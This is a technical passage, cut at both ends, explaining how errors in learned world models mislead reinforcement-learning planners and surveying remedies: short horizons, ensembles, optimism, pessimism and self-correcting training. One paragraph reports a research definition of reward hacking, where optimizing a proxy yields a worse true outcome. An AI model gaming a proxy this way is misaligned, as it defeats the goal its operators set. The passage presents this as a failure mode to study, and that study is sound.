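Since small reversals may do little harm, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also defines a version with a tolerance $\varepsilon$. A reversal now counts only if $\pi$ is truly better than $\pi'$ by more than $\varepsilon$ and the model prefers $\pi'$ by more than $\varepsilon$. Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives

$$\left[J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi)\right] + \left[\hat J(\pi') - J(\pi')\right] > 2\varepsilon$$

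Each bracket is the model's error on one policy, which the simulation lemma limits. If that limit is no larger than $\varepsilon$, the sum can't exceed $2\varepsilon$, so no such reversal exists. The largest $h$ that meets this condition is the safe horizon, $H$. Setting the limit equal to $\varepsilon$ and solving the resulting quadratic equation gives

$$H \;=\; \frac{1+\varepsilon}{2} \;+\; \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta} + \left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2}\right)^{2}}$$

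With a tolerance of 1, which is the most the agent can earn in one step, the formula simplifies to $1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$. An error of $\delta = 0.01$ then gives a safe horizon of 11 steps, and $\delta = 0.0001$ gives 101. The model's error has to be a hundred times smaller for the agent to plan about ten times further ahead.

A tolerance of 1 becomes stricter as the horizon grows, because it is 9 percent of the largest possible return at a horizon of 11 but only 1 percent at 101. If the tolerance is instead a fixed share $c$ of the largest possible return, the same calculation gives a safe horizon of $1 + c/\big((1-c)\delta\big)$. The horizon then grows almost in proportion to the model's accuracy:

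| Model error $\delta$ | Safe horizon, tolerance 1 | Safe horizon, tolerance 10% of the largest return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 33 | 112 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 1,112 |

These horizons can't be extended without further assumptions. Suppose a robot can hold a cube with grip A, which never slips, or grip B, which slips with probability 0.01 at each step, and its model swaps these probabilities. At an effective horizon of 11, the true returns are 11 for A and 10 for B, but the model predicts 10 for A and 11 for B. The robot therefore chooses B and loses exactly 1 in return, which equals the tolerance. At a horizon of 101, the same error leads it to choose B for a return of 50.5 when A would give 101.

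Most model errors are less damaging than this. The paper calculated the largest reversal for two exploitable models of a three-state task with an effective horizon of 10. The model with the larger error ($\delta = 0.81$) caused the smaller reversal, 0.66 compared with a worst case of 8.79. The model with $\delta = 0.64$ caused a reversal of 4.35, compared with a worst case of 8.52. A third model, with $\delta = 0.14$, had no reversal among the policies tested.

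*Certified World Models* (2026) estimates a usable planning depth from how fast small errors grow in the learned model. It reports depths of 82 and 156 steps for two versions of a model, but planning worked best at about half those depths, 41 and 78 steps. According to the paper, planning to the estimated depth did slightly worse than planning to a depth chosen by trial. A separate test on Acrobot, a two-link pendulum, was inconclusive.

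### Why a reversal may not matter

The exploitation theorem shows that a reversed pair of policies exists, but the pair may be unimportant. The theorem applies even to a model with $\delta$ of one in a billion. At an effective horizon of 100, such a model can't reverse two policies by more than about 0.00001. According to the paper, small, rare reversals are unlikely to be a safety concern.

When a model ranks two policies in the wrong order, the error harms a planner only if it changes which policy the planner chooses. If the model swaps the two worst policies but ranks the best one first, a planner that finds the top-ranked policy still chooses correctly. Planners can also miss a ranking error because they search only some of the possible policies, and penalties such as the one in Dreamer 4 keep them close to recorded behaviour. But a search moves towards high predicted returns, so it may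 reach a rare error that random sampling would miss.

A stricter definition would count only failures that leave the agent worse off than before. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking this way. It starts with a base policy, such as typical human driving, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the base policy. Applied to world models, this definition would not count a case where the model ranks two policies in the wrong order if both improve on what the robot already does.

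### Shorter horizons when data are scarce

An agent can plan over a shorter horizon than its task sets. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) distinguish the discount factor that defines the true return from the one the planner uses. Lowering the planner's discount factor saves computation, and they show that it can also produce a better policy when the model is learned from limited data.

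"The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy" explains the harm from planning too far ahead with an inaccurate model as a form of overfitting. If the planner considers only the immediate reward, errors in the transition probabilities can't affect its choice. As the discount factor rises, more policies could be optimal, depending on what the model predicts. With 10 states and 2 actions, the number can grow from 1 to at least 256 of the 1,024 deterministic policies. Having more candidates worsens the optimizer's curse, the tendency to choose options whose value is overestimated.

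Their limit on the planner's loss has a term for each side of this trade-off. Let $h_{\text{true}}$ and $h$ be the effective horizons of the task and the planner. For rewards between 0 and 1, known rewards, and $n$ samples of each action in each state, the loss is at most

$$(h_{\text{true}} - h) \;+\; 2h^2 \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n} \ln \frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,|\Pi|}{p}}$$

with probability at least $1-p$. $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that could be optimal at the planner's horizon. The first term is the cost of ignoring distant rewards, and the second is the cost of trusting an inaccurate model.

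The formula is more useful for showing the direction of the trade-off than for choosing a horizon. For the 10-state case with $h_{\text{true}} = 100$, $p = 0.05$ and all 1,024 policies counted, the upper limit on the loss is lowest at a planning horizon of about 3 with a thousand samples per action and state, and about 30 with a hundred thousand. Even with the larger data set, the formula guarantees only that the loss is below about 85, when the largest possible return is 100.

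Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems of this size and fitted models to between 5 and 50 short trajectories of random actions. The true discount factor was 0.99, but the best one for planning averaged between roughly 0.4 and 0.65, rising with the amount of data. Even the top of that range gives an effective horizon of less than three steps. In these problems, each action leads to one of five randomly chosen states, so the current action probably has little effect on the distant future. A short horizon would do much more harm in a task that gives a reward only after a long sequence of correct actions.

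To choose the horizon in practice, they also fitted one model to part of the data, planned in it with several discount factors, and scored the resulting policies in a second model fitted to the rest. This did almost as well as the best fixed discount factor at each data size. The method suits small problems in which random actions cover every state. It would be less reliable for a robot whose plans reach states outside the data, because both models could make the same errors there.

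### Short rollouts from real states

An agent can also shorten its rollouts without ignoring distant rewards. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, introduced an algorithm called MBPO, short for model-based policy optimization, that does this as follows:

1. The agent acts in the real environment and stores every state it visits.
2. It trains an ensemble of world models on the stored transitions.
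3. It picks stored states at random and runs the current policy from each one for $k$ steps in the model.
4. It trains the policy on these short rollouts with soft actor-critic, a model-free algorithm that also learns to estimate the return after each action.

The learned return estimate accounts for rewards after the rollout ends, so a 1,000-step task doesn't need a 1,000-step rollout. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares using short rollouts to using an economic model only near the conditions where it is valid. Short rollouts have their own errors because the return estimate can be wrong. Without that estimate, though, the policy would become short-sighted, as *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows for the most extreme case.

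Janner and colleagues at first found no theoretical reason to use the model at all. Let $\epsilon_\pi$ measure how far the current policy has moved from the one that collected the data, and let $\epsilon_m$ be the model's error on those data. Their first analysis assumed that the model's error under the current policy could be as large as $\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi$. Apart from a common factor, each extra step in the model then adds that amount to the possible error in the return, and removes at most $\epsilon_\pi$ by letting the current policy act for one step longer. The increase always exceeds the reduction, so the best rollout length is zero.

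They then measured how fast the model's error grew as the policy changed. The more data the model had, the more slowly its error grew. If $\epsilon_{m'}$ is the actual error under the new policy, the possible error in the return is proportional to

$$\gamma^k h\, \epsilon_\pi + k\, \epsilon_{m'}$$

Using the model for at least one step now helps whenever $\epsilon_{m'}$ is smaller than $\epsilon_\pi$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\epsilon_\pi = 0.1$ and $\epsilon_{m'} = 0.05$, the expression is lowest at about 69 steps.

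In practice, much shorter rollouts worked best. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule started with one step and increased to 15 during training. Using one-step rollouts throughout kept much of the benefit. The policy could still learn from 200-step rollouts, but less effectively, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate. On Ant, a four-legged robot, MBPO did as well after 300,000 real steps as soft actor-critic alone did after 3 million.

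Janner and colleagues also checked for model exploitation by comparing a trained policy's returns in the model and in the real environment. On Hopper, the two were highly correlated, and across their tasks the model tended to underestimate the real return. A policy that exploited the model would usually get higher returns in the model than in the real environment. They suggest that short rollouts leave few errors to exploit, but MBPO also uses an ensemble and keeps collecting real data, which may also help prevent exploitation.

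A fixed rollout length is still the same for every state, even though a model may predict free movement accurately for 50 steps but mispredict a collision after just one. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) trains the agent to estimate the accumulated model error around each state and set its planning horizon to match. It reports that the agent learned more efficiently than the model-based and model-free methods it was compared with. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) similarly modifies MBPO to estimate where the model is reliable and adapt its rollouts to that estimate.

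### Better predictions can give worse control

The simulation lemma limits the damage from a model's worst error, but training usually reduces the average error on recorded data. A model with a lower prediction error therefore won't necessarily help a planner do better. The world model is trained to make the recorded transitions likely, while the planner uses it to earn reward, which played no part in the model's training. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) call this difference in aims objective mismatch in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*.

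"Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning" compared prediction accuracy and reward for 1,000 models of Cartpole and 2,400 models of Half-Cheetah. On recordings of expert behaviour, models that gave the data a higher likelihood tended to earn more reward. On data that covered the whole range of states, there was no clear trend. In another experiment on Cartpole, the reward peaked during training and then fell, while the model's error on held-out data was still slowly decreasing.

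In a third experiment, Lambert and colleagues searched for a model that predicts well but controls badly. They started with a Cartpole model whose planner earned a reward of 176. They adjusted only the model's last layer, about 1 percent of its weights, to lower the reward while penalizing any loss of likelihood on held-out data. The reward dropped to 98, and the likelihood improved slightly. The planned actions looked similar before and after, except for a peak at one moment that changed the outcome. Because the researchers searched for this failure, the result shows only that such models exist, not that ordinary training often produces them.

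A model can therefore have small errors almost everywhere and a harmful one when the pole is about to fall. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, review research that found model accuracy was often uncorrelated with the quality of actions. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes this mismatch as often acceptable for an agent with a single task, because its model needs to be accurate only in the situations its policy leads to. The mismatch becomes critical when the environment changes and the agent has to rely on the model in new situations.

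One remedy is to give more weight in training to the transitions that matter for the task. Lambert and colleagues weighted each training example by its closeness to an expert's trajectory, which helped their planner learn Cartpole from less data. But performance declined when the data lay too close to that trajectory, because the model had not learned what happens after a small deviation. The method also requires a good trajectory in advance, which is usually what the agent is trying to find.

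In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) train the model and policy on a single objective, a lower bound on the expected true return. A classifier learns to distinguish real transitions from predicted ones. The model learns to produce transitions that the classifier labels as real, and the policy learns to avoid states where the classifier labels the predictions as false. An algorithm loosely based on this objective performed about as well as earlier model-based methods, and better on some tasks where exploration is difficult.

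### Models that predict only what affects the return

A more radical response is to stop asking the model to predict every detail of the next state. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proposes that a model needs to match the environment only in the calculations a planner makes with it. The main such calculation is the Bellman update, which estimates the value of a state as

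$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma\, v(s') \,\right]$$

Here $r$ is the next reward, $s'$ is the next state, and $v$ is a function that assigns a value to each state. A model is value equivalent to the environment if it produces the same Bellman updates as the environment for every policy and value function in a given set.

Suppose a released cube is equally likely to roll left or right, and both positions have a value of 5. A model that always predicts left still produces the correct value update. Its total variation distance from reality is 0.5, so the simulation lemma allows a large error in the return, but this mistake causes none. The model can also ignore the cube's colour and the grain of the table. Grimm argues that this principle, called value equivalence, helps explain why several earlier systems succeeded, including MuZero, which learned to play Go, chess and Atari games by planning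 with a learned model.

If the set of value functions includes the true one for each policy, the model predicts those policies' returns exactly and therefore ranks them in the correct order. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) contrasts this approach with classical model learning, which may model aspects of the environment that are irrelevant to the task.

Ignoring those aspects has drawbacks. If a new task rewards the robot only when the cube rolls right, the model that always predicts left becomes useless, while an accurate model would need only the new reward function. Janner and colleagues point out that models whose predictions don't have to match real observations lose a source of training signal, so they may need more real data. The guarantee also covers only the chosen set of policies. A planner searches for policies that outperform the ones it already has, and the model may overrate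 a new policy even if it is exactly right about all the old ones.

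## Ensembles and new data as remedies during online learning

Shortening the planning horizon or changing the training loss can reduce the harm from a world model's errors, but neither change shows where the errors are. An agent that learns online can look for them by comparing the predictions of several models that fit its data equally well. When the predictions for a plan differ, the agent can try the plan and retrain the models on the result.

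### Averaging instead of trusting one model

Some early work on this idea came from industrial control. Schneider's 1996 paper *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning* considered a production line that runs conservatively, so its records cover only a narrow range of operation. The managers want faster responses but can't risk losing much production. Schneider simulated a similar problem with a pole balanced on a cart. The agent had to move the cart 17 units to a target as quickly as possible and never drop the pole, even while learning. Dropping it added a penalty of 1,000,000.

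Schneider started with 50 transitions from a simple balancing controller that stayed near the target. He fitted a model that predicts a probability distribution for the next state that widens where data are scarce. A planner that treated the model as correct moved the cart safely from 12 units away but crashed when the cart started further out. Its best path used pole angles and speeds far from the recorded ones.

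His own planner averaged over the whole distribution. If $L(s,a)$ is the immediate cost of an action and $V(s)$ the lowest expected cost from state $s$ onwards, then

$$V(s) = \min_a \left\{ L(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right] \right\}$$

where the expectation covers all the next states $s'$ that the model considers possible. Under this rule, a 1 percent chance of dropping the pole adds 10,000 to the expected cost, and the entire first trip cost only 12,393. The planner therefore kept the pole within about 7 degrees of vertical and let the cart overshoot the target instead of braking hard. Each trip provided data for a better model, and the cart moved more aggressively on the next one. The second trip cost 7,114 and the third 6,270, and the agent never dropped the pole.

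This rule has no separate penalty for uncertainty. The planner was cautious because dropping the pole was assigned such a high cost. If that cost had been only 100, a 1 percent risk of dropping the pole would have added just 1 to the expected cost.

*PILCO* (Deisenroth and Rasmussen, 2011) explains why relying on one model is risky when data are scarce. Many functions can fit a few data points but differ widely away from them. If the agent picks one function, the predictions it makes far from the data are "essentially arbitrary", but the planner treats them as certain. PILCO instead uses a Gaussian process, which assigns probabilities to all the functions that might explain the data. It then adjusts the policy to improve its expected performance across those functions. With 17.5 seconds of experience on a real cart, PILCO learned to swing a hanging pole upright and balance it.

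Both methods treat the model's errors at successive steps as independent. Schneider points out that this is wrong for a smooth model, because a model that underestimates friction at one step will probably underestimate it at the next. Independent errors partly cancel over a rollout, so assuming independence can make long predictions look more certain than they are.

### Sending particles through an ensemble

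Gaussian processes learn quickly from small data sets, but according to Chua and colleagues, they scale poorly to many dimensions and often struggle with abrupt changes such as contact. Their algorithm, PETS, uses an ensemble of neural networks instead:

1. From $N$ recorded transitions, it creates five training sets by drawing $N$ transitions at random with replacement. Each set leaves out about 37 percent of the originals and repeats some of the others.
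2. It trains one network on each set to predict a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for the next state.
3. To score an action sequence, it makes many copies of the current state, called particles. At each step, one of the networks draws a random next state for each particle from its predicted distribution.
4. It averages the predicted rewards over all particles, and the cross-entropy method searches for the sequence with the highest average.

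For a state with one dimension, each network minimizes the average of

$$\frac{(s_{t+1} - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2} + \ln \sigma^2$$

A larger variance reduces the first term but increases the second, so the loss is lowest when $\sigma^2$ matches the network's typical squared error. Particles that follow the same network spread out because of the noise it predicts. Particles that follow different networks also separate where the networks disagree, and this disagreement reflects a lack of data. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020) explains that each particle's reward depends on its full trajectory, so the score includes the consequences of early disagreements.

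Suppose one of five networks predicts that a hard push will leave the cube on its spot, while the other four predict that the cube will slide off the table. A planner that used only the first network would assign the push the full reward. PETS averages the five predictions, so it assigns the push a fifth of the full reward, and it will choose a gentler push if the networks all predict that the gentler push will earn more than that.

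Chua and colleagues describe two ways to assign particles to networks. A particle can keep the same network throughout the rollout, which is consistent with real dynamics that don't change from step to step. It can also switch to a randomly chosen network at each step, so one network's errors are less likely to build up along a path.

### Training a policy that can't rely on one model

Kurutach and colleagues first trained a policy inside a single model of Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot. In each round, the agent collected real data, retrained the model, and improved the policy inside it. By the end of each round's policy training, the predicted return had risen while the real return had fallen. When they trained policies inside an ensemble instead, switching networks at every step worked best.

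The ME-TRPO algorithm trains several models on the same data, each with different starting weights and a different order of examples. At every step of an imagined rollout, it picks one of these models at random to predict the next state. It improves the policy with TRPO, a model-free algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy.

The ensemble also determines when training should stop. After every five updates, ME-TRPO checks how many of its models predict a higher return for the new policy than for the old one. Training continues as long as more than 70 percent do. If the share falls below that, the algorithm allows a few more updates in case the policy recovers, then collects more data from the real environment.

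With five models, a policy change passes if at least four predict an improvement. Suppose a change has no real effect, and each model is independently as likely to predict a gain as a loss. The change would pass half the time with one model, 19 percent of the time with five, and 2 percent of the time with twenty. In practice, the models' errors are not independent, so a larger ensemble provides less protection than these figures suggest.

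Kurutach and colleagues compared ensembles of 5, 10 and 20 models with a single model. Performance kept improving as they added models, especially on Half-Cheetah and the four-legged Ant, where the dynamics are harder to learn. Across six simulated robots, ME-TRPO matched leading model-free algorithms with about a hundredth of the real data. But it was computationally heavy, taking about 10 hours per run on Swimmer and 110 on Ant, mostly to train the ensemble.

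They also tried using the mean or median of the models' predictions as the next state. The policy still overfitted, and on Half-Cheetah its real performance fell later in training. An average prediction is still a single prediction with its own errors, and it doesn't show how much the models disagree. For example, suppose five models predict that a push will move the cube 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 centimetres, and the agent earns a reward only for a distance within half a centimetre of 10. The mean is 10, so the policy earns the simulated reward every time. If the algorithm picks a model at random, the policy earns the reward only one time in five, so training favours a more reliable push.

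Using one model for an entire rollout and a different one for the next also allowed overfitting, probably because the policy can still exploit a model's errors whenever it gets that model. If a trick requires one particular model out of five for ten consecutive steps, it works in a fifth of rollouts when the model stays fixed, but only about one in ten million times when a model is chosen at random at every step.

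### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Averaging reduces only the errors on which the models differ. Suppose each model's error in a plan's return has a shared part with variance $\sigma_c^2$ and an independent part with variance $\sigma_e^2$. The average prediction of $K$ models then has an error variance of

$$\sigma_c^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{K}$$

Adding models shrinks the second term but doesn't affect the first. The earlier example with 90 good, familiar plans and 10 bad, unfamiliar ones shows how much this matters.

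| Models averaged | Bad plan chosen, independent errors | Bad plan chosen, half the error variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 54% |
| 5 | 2% | 31% |
| 20 | Almost never | 25% |
| Unlimited | Never | 23% |

Disagreement between the models reflects only the independent part of their errors. In the half-shared case, each model's error on an unfamiliar plan has a true standard deviation of 5, but a planner that estimated it from disagreement would get about 3.5.

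Models in an ensemble often share errors because they have the same architecture and learn from the same data. In the earlier example where the cube slides off the table at full force, every network that can only fit a straight line would learn the same line from enough random pushes, so they would all wrongly predict that full force is best. The faulty position labels in the Wall task could also cause the same errors in every model trained on them. But a penalty on ensemble disagreement improved planning in that task, so the models' predictions must have differed for at least some of the failing plans.

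Recent experiments by Bhamidipaty and colleagues give indirect evidence of how well disagreement tracks error. Their method, RENEW, corrects a world model with judgments of realism and uses disagreement between three models to choose where to collect those judgments. They compared this with choosing starting states at random, and gave both methods 100,000 judgments. The error scales differ between tasks.

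| Task | Error, random choice | Error, chosen by disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding-tile puzzle, 3 × 3 | 0.419 | 0.207 |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 0.043 | 0.026 |
| Maze, 10 × 10 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Mountain Car | 0.0004 | 0.0050 |
| Acrobot | 15.1 | 18.6 |

Choosing training examples by disagreement helped in two of the three puzzles, but choosing them at random worked better on the two control tasks. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that disagreement is a noisier sign of error when states are continuous. However, in another training setup with far fewer model updates, choosing by disagreement did much better on Acrobot (26.3 compared with 36.0). The experiment measured how useful disagreement was for choosing training examples, but did not directly measure its correlation with error.

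### Letting the agent find the errors

Model exploitation can help correct the model during online learning, without the agent having to detect errors in advance. If the model overrates a plan, the planner will tend to choose it, the agent will carry it out, and the disappointing result will become training data.

Kurutach and colleagues found that guarding too strictly against the exploitation of model errors could slow learning. In one experiment, they stopped policy training according to the policy's real return, which an agent would not normally know. This rule was not the best because it was too cautious, leaving too little exploration to learn a good model. The ensemble's stopping rule performed well across the environments.

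The correction works well when failure does little harm, the agent can start again, and the model can learn from what happened. A simulated robot that falls over, for example, can restart. But a planner may find many errors, and each real trial may correct only one. In the same nine-to-one mix, a planner that compares a thousand plans will find about six bad plans with higher predicted returns than the best familiar plan. If each trial corrects only the plan it tested, the agent has to try about six bad plans before it settles on a good one. With ten thousand plans, it has to try about 57. A network that learns to avoid similar plans after one failure would need fewer trials.

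New data can't correct a model that is too simple to represent the truth. Suppose the agent adds its failed full-force pushes to the data and fits the straight line again. After a thousand random pushes and a thousand failures at full force, the predicted return at full force drops from 9.95 to about 2.5. But the line still slopes upwards, so the planner will keep choosing full force however many failures the agent records.

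Sometimes even one failure is unacceptable. In Schneider's task, the agent could have learned a lot about large pole angles by dropping the pole, but the task required not dropping it. He argues that a real production line may require restrained exploration. His planner collected new data gradually, on trips that it predicted it could complete safely.

### Seeking uncertainty or avoiding it

The planner tends to test plans that the model overrates, but it may never try one that the model underrates. Suppose pushing the cube earns 10, and lifting it would earn 12, but the model predicts only 6 for lifting. The planner keeps choosing to push, so the agent never collects the data that would correct the model.

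Optimistic methods encourage the agent to try unfamiliar actions by making them look attractive. In R-Max, published by Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz in 2002, the agent assumes that any action it has not tried often enough in a given state leads to the highest possible reward. When it plans with this model, it either earns close to the best possible return or reaches an action it needs to learn about. R-Max deliberately gives the planner false predictions to exploit and relies on real experience to correct them. The method is practical only when the agent can try every action in every state. A robot arm with seven motors and ten settings per motor, for example, has ten million possible actions in each state.

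PILCO seeks uncertainty only when it is far from its goal. *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (2015) explains that this comes from the cost function. If $d$ is the distance from the goal and $w$ is a chosen width, the cost is

$$c = 1 - e^{-d^2/(2w^2)}$$

This cost is close to 1 at any large distance from the goal, so missing by even more adds little to it. For example, suppose $w$ is 10 centimetres and the model predicts that the cube will end up 30 centimetres from its spot. If the prediction is certain, the cost is 0.99. If it has a standard deviation of 30 centimetres along the line, the expected cost is only 0.80, because the cube might end up near the spot. If the model predicts that the cube will end up exactly on the spot, the same uncertainty raises the expected cost from 0 to 0.68. The policy therefore explores when it expects to miss the goal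 and becomes cautious when it expects to reach it.

An agent can also explore before it starts planning for reward. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes PEARL, a controller based on PETS that first takes actions to reach the states where its predictions have the highest variance. But an agent that explores only where it is uncertain can use many trials on states that no good policy would visit.

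Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *COPlanner*, combine optimism in the real environment with caution inside the model. At each step, the agent's policy proposes a few actions, and an ensemble predicts what would follow each one over the next few steps. COPlanner chooses the action with the highest total of

$$\sum_i \left( r_i + \alpha\, u_i \right)$$

where $r_i$ is the predicted reward at step $i$ and $u_i$ is the variance between the models' predictions. When the agent acts in the real environment, $\alpha$ is positive, so uncertainty counts as a bonus. When it generates imagined rollouts to train the policy, $\alpha$ is negative, so uncertainty counts as a penalty.

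Suppose a familiar push has a total predicted reward of 10 and a total uncertainty of 1, while an unfamiliar one has a predicted reward of 9 and an uncertainty of 4. With $\alpha = 1$ in the real environment, the scores are 11 and 13, so the agent tries the unfamiliar push. With $\alpha = -2$ inside the model, the scores are 8 and 1, so the policy trains on the familiar one. If the real trial goes well and the models' predictions for it converge, the penalty shrinks and the policy can learn to use the new push.

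Wang and colleagues added COPlanner to MBPO, the algorithm that trains a policy on short rollouts from real states. On a simulated walking task, this reduced the number of real steps needed to reach a score of 700 from 100,000 to about 60,000. On four tasks, they also found that combining optimistic exploration with caution worked better than using either alone. Exploration by itself still improved learning substantially on all four. Caution helped less, and on the two tasks with camera images it sometimes slowed early learning or prevented the agent from finding a useful policy.

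These results suggest that when failure does little harm, new data correct a model more effectively than caution does. Caution would matter more on Schneider's production line, where an unfamiliar action could be very expensive. An offline agent can't collect new data, so it can use ensemble disagreement only to avoid uncertain plans.

### Training a model to recover from its own errors

When a model is too simple to be correct everywhere, training can still make its errors less harmful. *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2017) illustrates this with Shooter, a small video game in which the player fires at three targets. The player loses 1 point for each shot and gains 10 for each hit, plus another 10 if the hit lands in line with a bullseye that moves back and forth across the target. The model predicts the next image from the current one alone, which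 isn't always enough to determine which way a bullseye is moving.

The player could ignore the bullseyes and still score well. But in a rollout, a wrongly predicted bullseye produces an image that never occurs in the game. The model has not trained on such images, so it makes more mistakes at the next step, and within a few steps the targets themselves tend to disappear. A planner that uses this model therefore can't predict any reward from shooting, even though the model has the lowest one-step error possible for its design.

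Talvitie's remedy is to run the same actions in the real game and in the model, then change the training examples. Ordinary training pairs each real state with the real state that follows it. His method replaces the input with the model's own prediction:

$$(s_t, a_t) \to s_{t+1} \qquad\text{becomes}\qquad (\hat s_t, a_t) \to s_{t+1}$$

The model learns to return to a realistic image after a mistake. It still can't predict the bullseyes, but its targets stay on the screen. With moving bullseyes, an agent using this method learned to play well, while agents with ordinary training did not. When the bullseyes stayed still and the model could be exactly right, ordinary training worked better.

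Talvitie proves that, in deterministic environments, error on these altered examples bounds the error in predicted return more tightly than ordinary one-step error does. The proof applies to policies whose actions don't depend on the state, such as random ones. The method can fail when the environment is random. Suppose a coin lands heads in reality but tails in the model's rollout, then stays where it landed. Training would teach the model that a coin showing tails will show heads next. Even a perfect model would produce such a misleading example half the time.

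The method can also make a model worse. If a target has disappeared from the predicted image but is still present in the real one, the model learns that targets can appear from nowhere. This error corrupts later rollouts, which then produce worse training examples. In one experiment with still bullseyes, performance collapsed as the training rollouts became longer, although the model could have learned the game perfectly. Either using a separate model for each rollout step or keeping the training rollouts short prevented the collapse.

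*Plan To Predict* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) also trains a model on its own rollouts, but with the agent's current policy. The model learns to minimize its total error over many steps, even if this makes some individual predictions worse. In the paper's example, a simulated ant falls at random on either side of a wall, and the model is less accurate on one side. The model can reduce its total error by predicting more often that the ant lands on the other side. This keeps rollouts where the model is accurate, but the model then underestimates the chance of landing on the less familiar side, which would be a problem if that side were dangerous.

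Training can also target the model's mistakes. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* does this by slightly altering states and actions. Such methods need the correct outcome for each altered example. Assuming that a small change leaves the outcome the same is usually right for a cube in the middle of the table, but may be wrong for one at the edge. Carrying out the altered plan would show the correct outcome, but would require another real trial.

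### Correcting a model without another trial

RENEW avoids that trial by asking someone to compare two rollouts instead. Bhamidipaty and colleagues turn each comparison into a training signal for the model. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the probabilities that the model gives to two rollouts, $A$ and $B$. If the person says that $A$ is more realistic, training minimizes

$$-\ln \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}$$

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.2 to the realistic rollout and 0.6 to the impossible one. The loss is 1.39. If training changes the probabilities to 0.5 and 0.3, the loss drops to 0.47.

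The comparisons can also damage predictions that were already correct. On Sokoban, the model's error rose from 0.038 to 0.043 when Bhamidipaty and colleagues chose the starting states at random, but fell to 0.026 when they chose them by disagreement. They suggest that random choice uses many updates on situations the model already predicts well, and can overwrite what it has learned about them.

Choosing comparisons by model disagreement helped less in larger mazes. With 1,600 comparisons, it was 6.8 percentage points more accurate than random choice in five-by-five mazes, but only 1.7 points more accurate in twenty-by-twenty ones. It is also less likely to find errors that all the models share. If three models all predict that the cube can pass through the gripper, RENEW will rarely select that prediction for comparison, even though a person would spot the mistake immediately.

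## Pessimism when no new data can be collected

When an agent learning online overrates a plan, it can try the plan, get a worse result than predicted, and correct the error. An offline agent gets no such feedback, so it may update its policy thousands of times against the same error, which is revealed only when the agent acts in the real environment after learning has ended.

In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) trained policies inside models of four simulated robots, using fixed data sets and no protection against model errors. At first the policies did about as well in the real simulator as those from established model-free offline methods. But after a few hundred rounds of policy improvement, performance could drop quickly on three of the four robots.

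An agent that can't correct its model's errors can still avoid plans that may depend on them. The usual method is pessimism, which scores a policy by a deliberately low estimate of its return wherever the data leave that return uncertain. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with the optimism of online methods such as R-Max. Offline, a bonus for uncertain actions would lead the agent to choose actions with little data behind them, and it would learn nothing from them.

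### Three plans and one penalty

Suppose an offline agent has to choose between three plans for moving a cube. One resembles the recorded data. The other two are unfamiliar, and one would work well while the other would fail. For each plan, the agent predicts the return and adds up the estimated uncertainty over all steps. It then scores the plan by its predicted return minus $\lambda$ times its total uncertainty.

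| Plan | True return | Total uncertainty | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 2 | Score, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 78 | 2 | 80 | 78 | 76 | **72** |
| Unfamiliar and bad | 20 | 30 | **120** | 90 | 60 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar and good | 105 | 12 | 110 | **98** | **86** | 62 |

With $\lambda = 0$, the score is just the predicted return, so the agent picks the bad plan and receives 20 instead of 120. With $\lambda$ at 1 or 2, it picks the good unfamiliar plan. With $\lambda = 4$, it picks the familiar plan and gives up 27 points of return. Any value between about 0.56 and 3 leads to the best choice, but the agent can't work out this range because it doesn't know the true returns.

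The result also depends on the uncertainty estimates. If the agent estimated the bad plan's total uncertainty as 5 instead of 30, it would choose that plan for every $\lambda$ up to about 13 and the familiar plan for larger values, so no value of $\lambda$ would lead it to choose the good unfamiliar plan.

### Subtracting uncertainty from each reward

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, built an algorithm around this penalty. It modifies MBPO, which trains a policy on short rollouts from recorded states:

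1. The algorithm trains seven neural networks on the recorded transitions and keeps the five that best predict a held-out set.
2. It picks a recorded state and runs the current policy from there, usually for one or five steps, with a randomly chosen network predicting each step.
3. It replaces each predicted reward $\hat r$ with a lower one, $\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$, where $u$ is the estimated uncertainty.
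4. It trains the policy on a mixture of 5 percent recorded and 95 percent predicted transitions, then returns to step 2.

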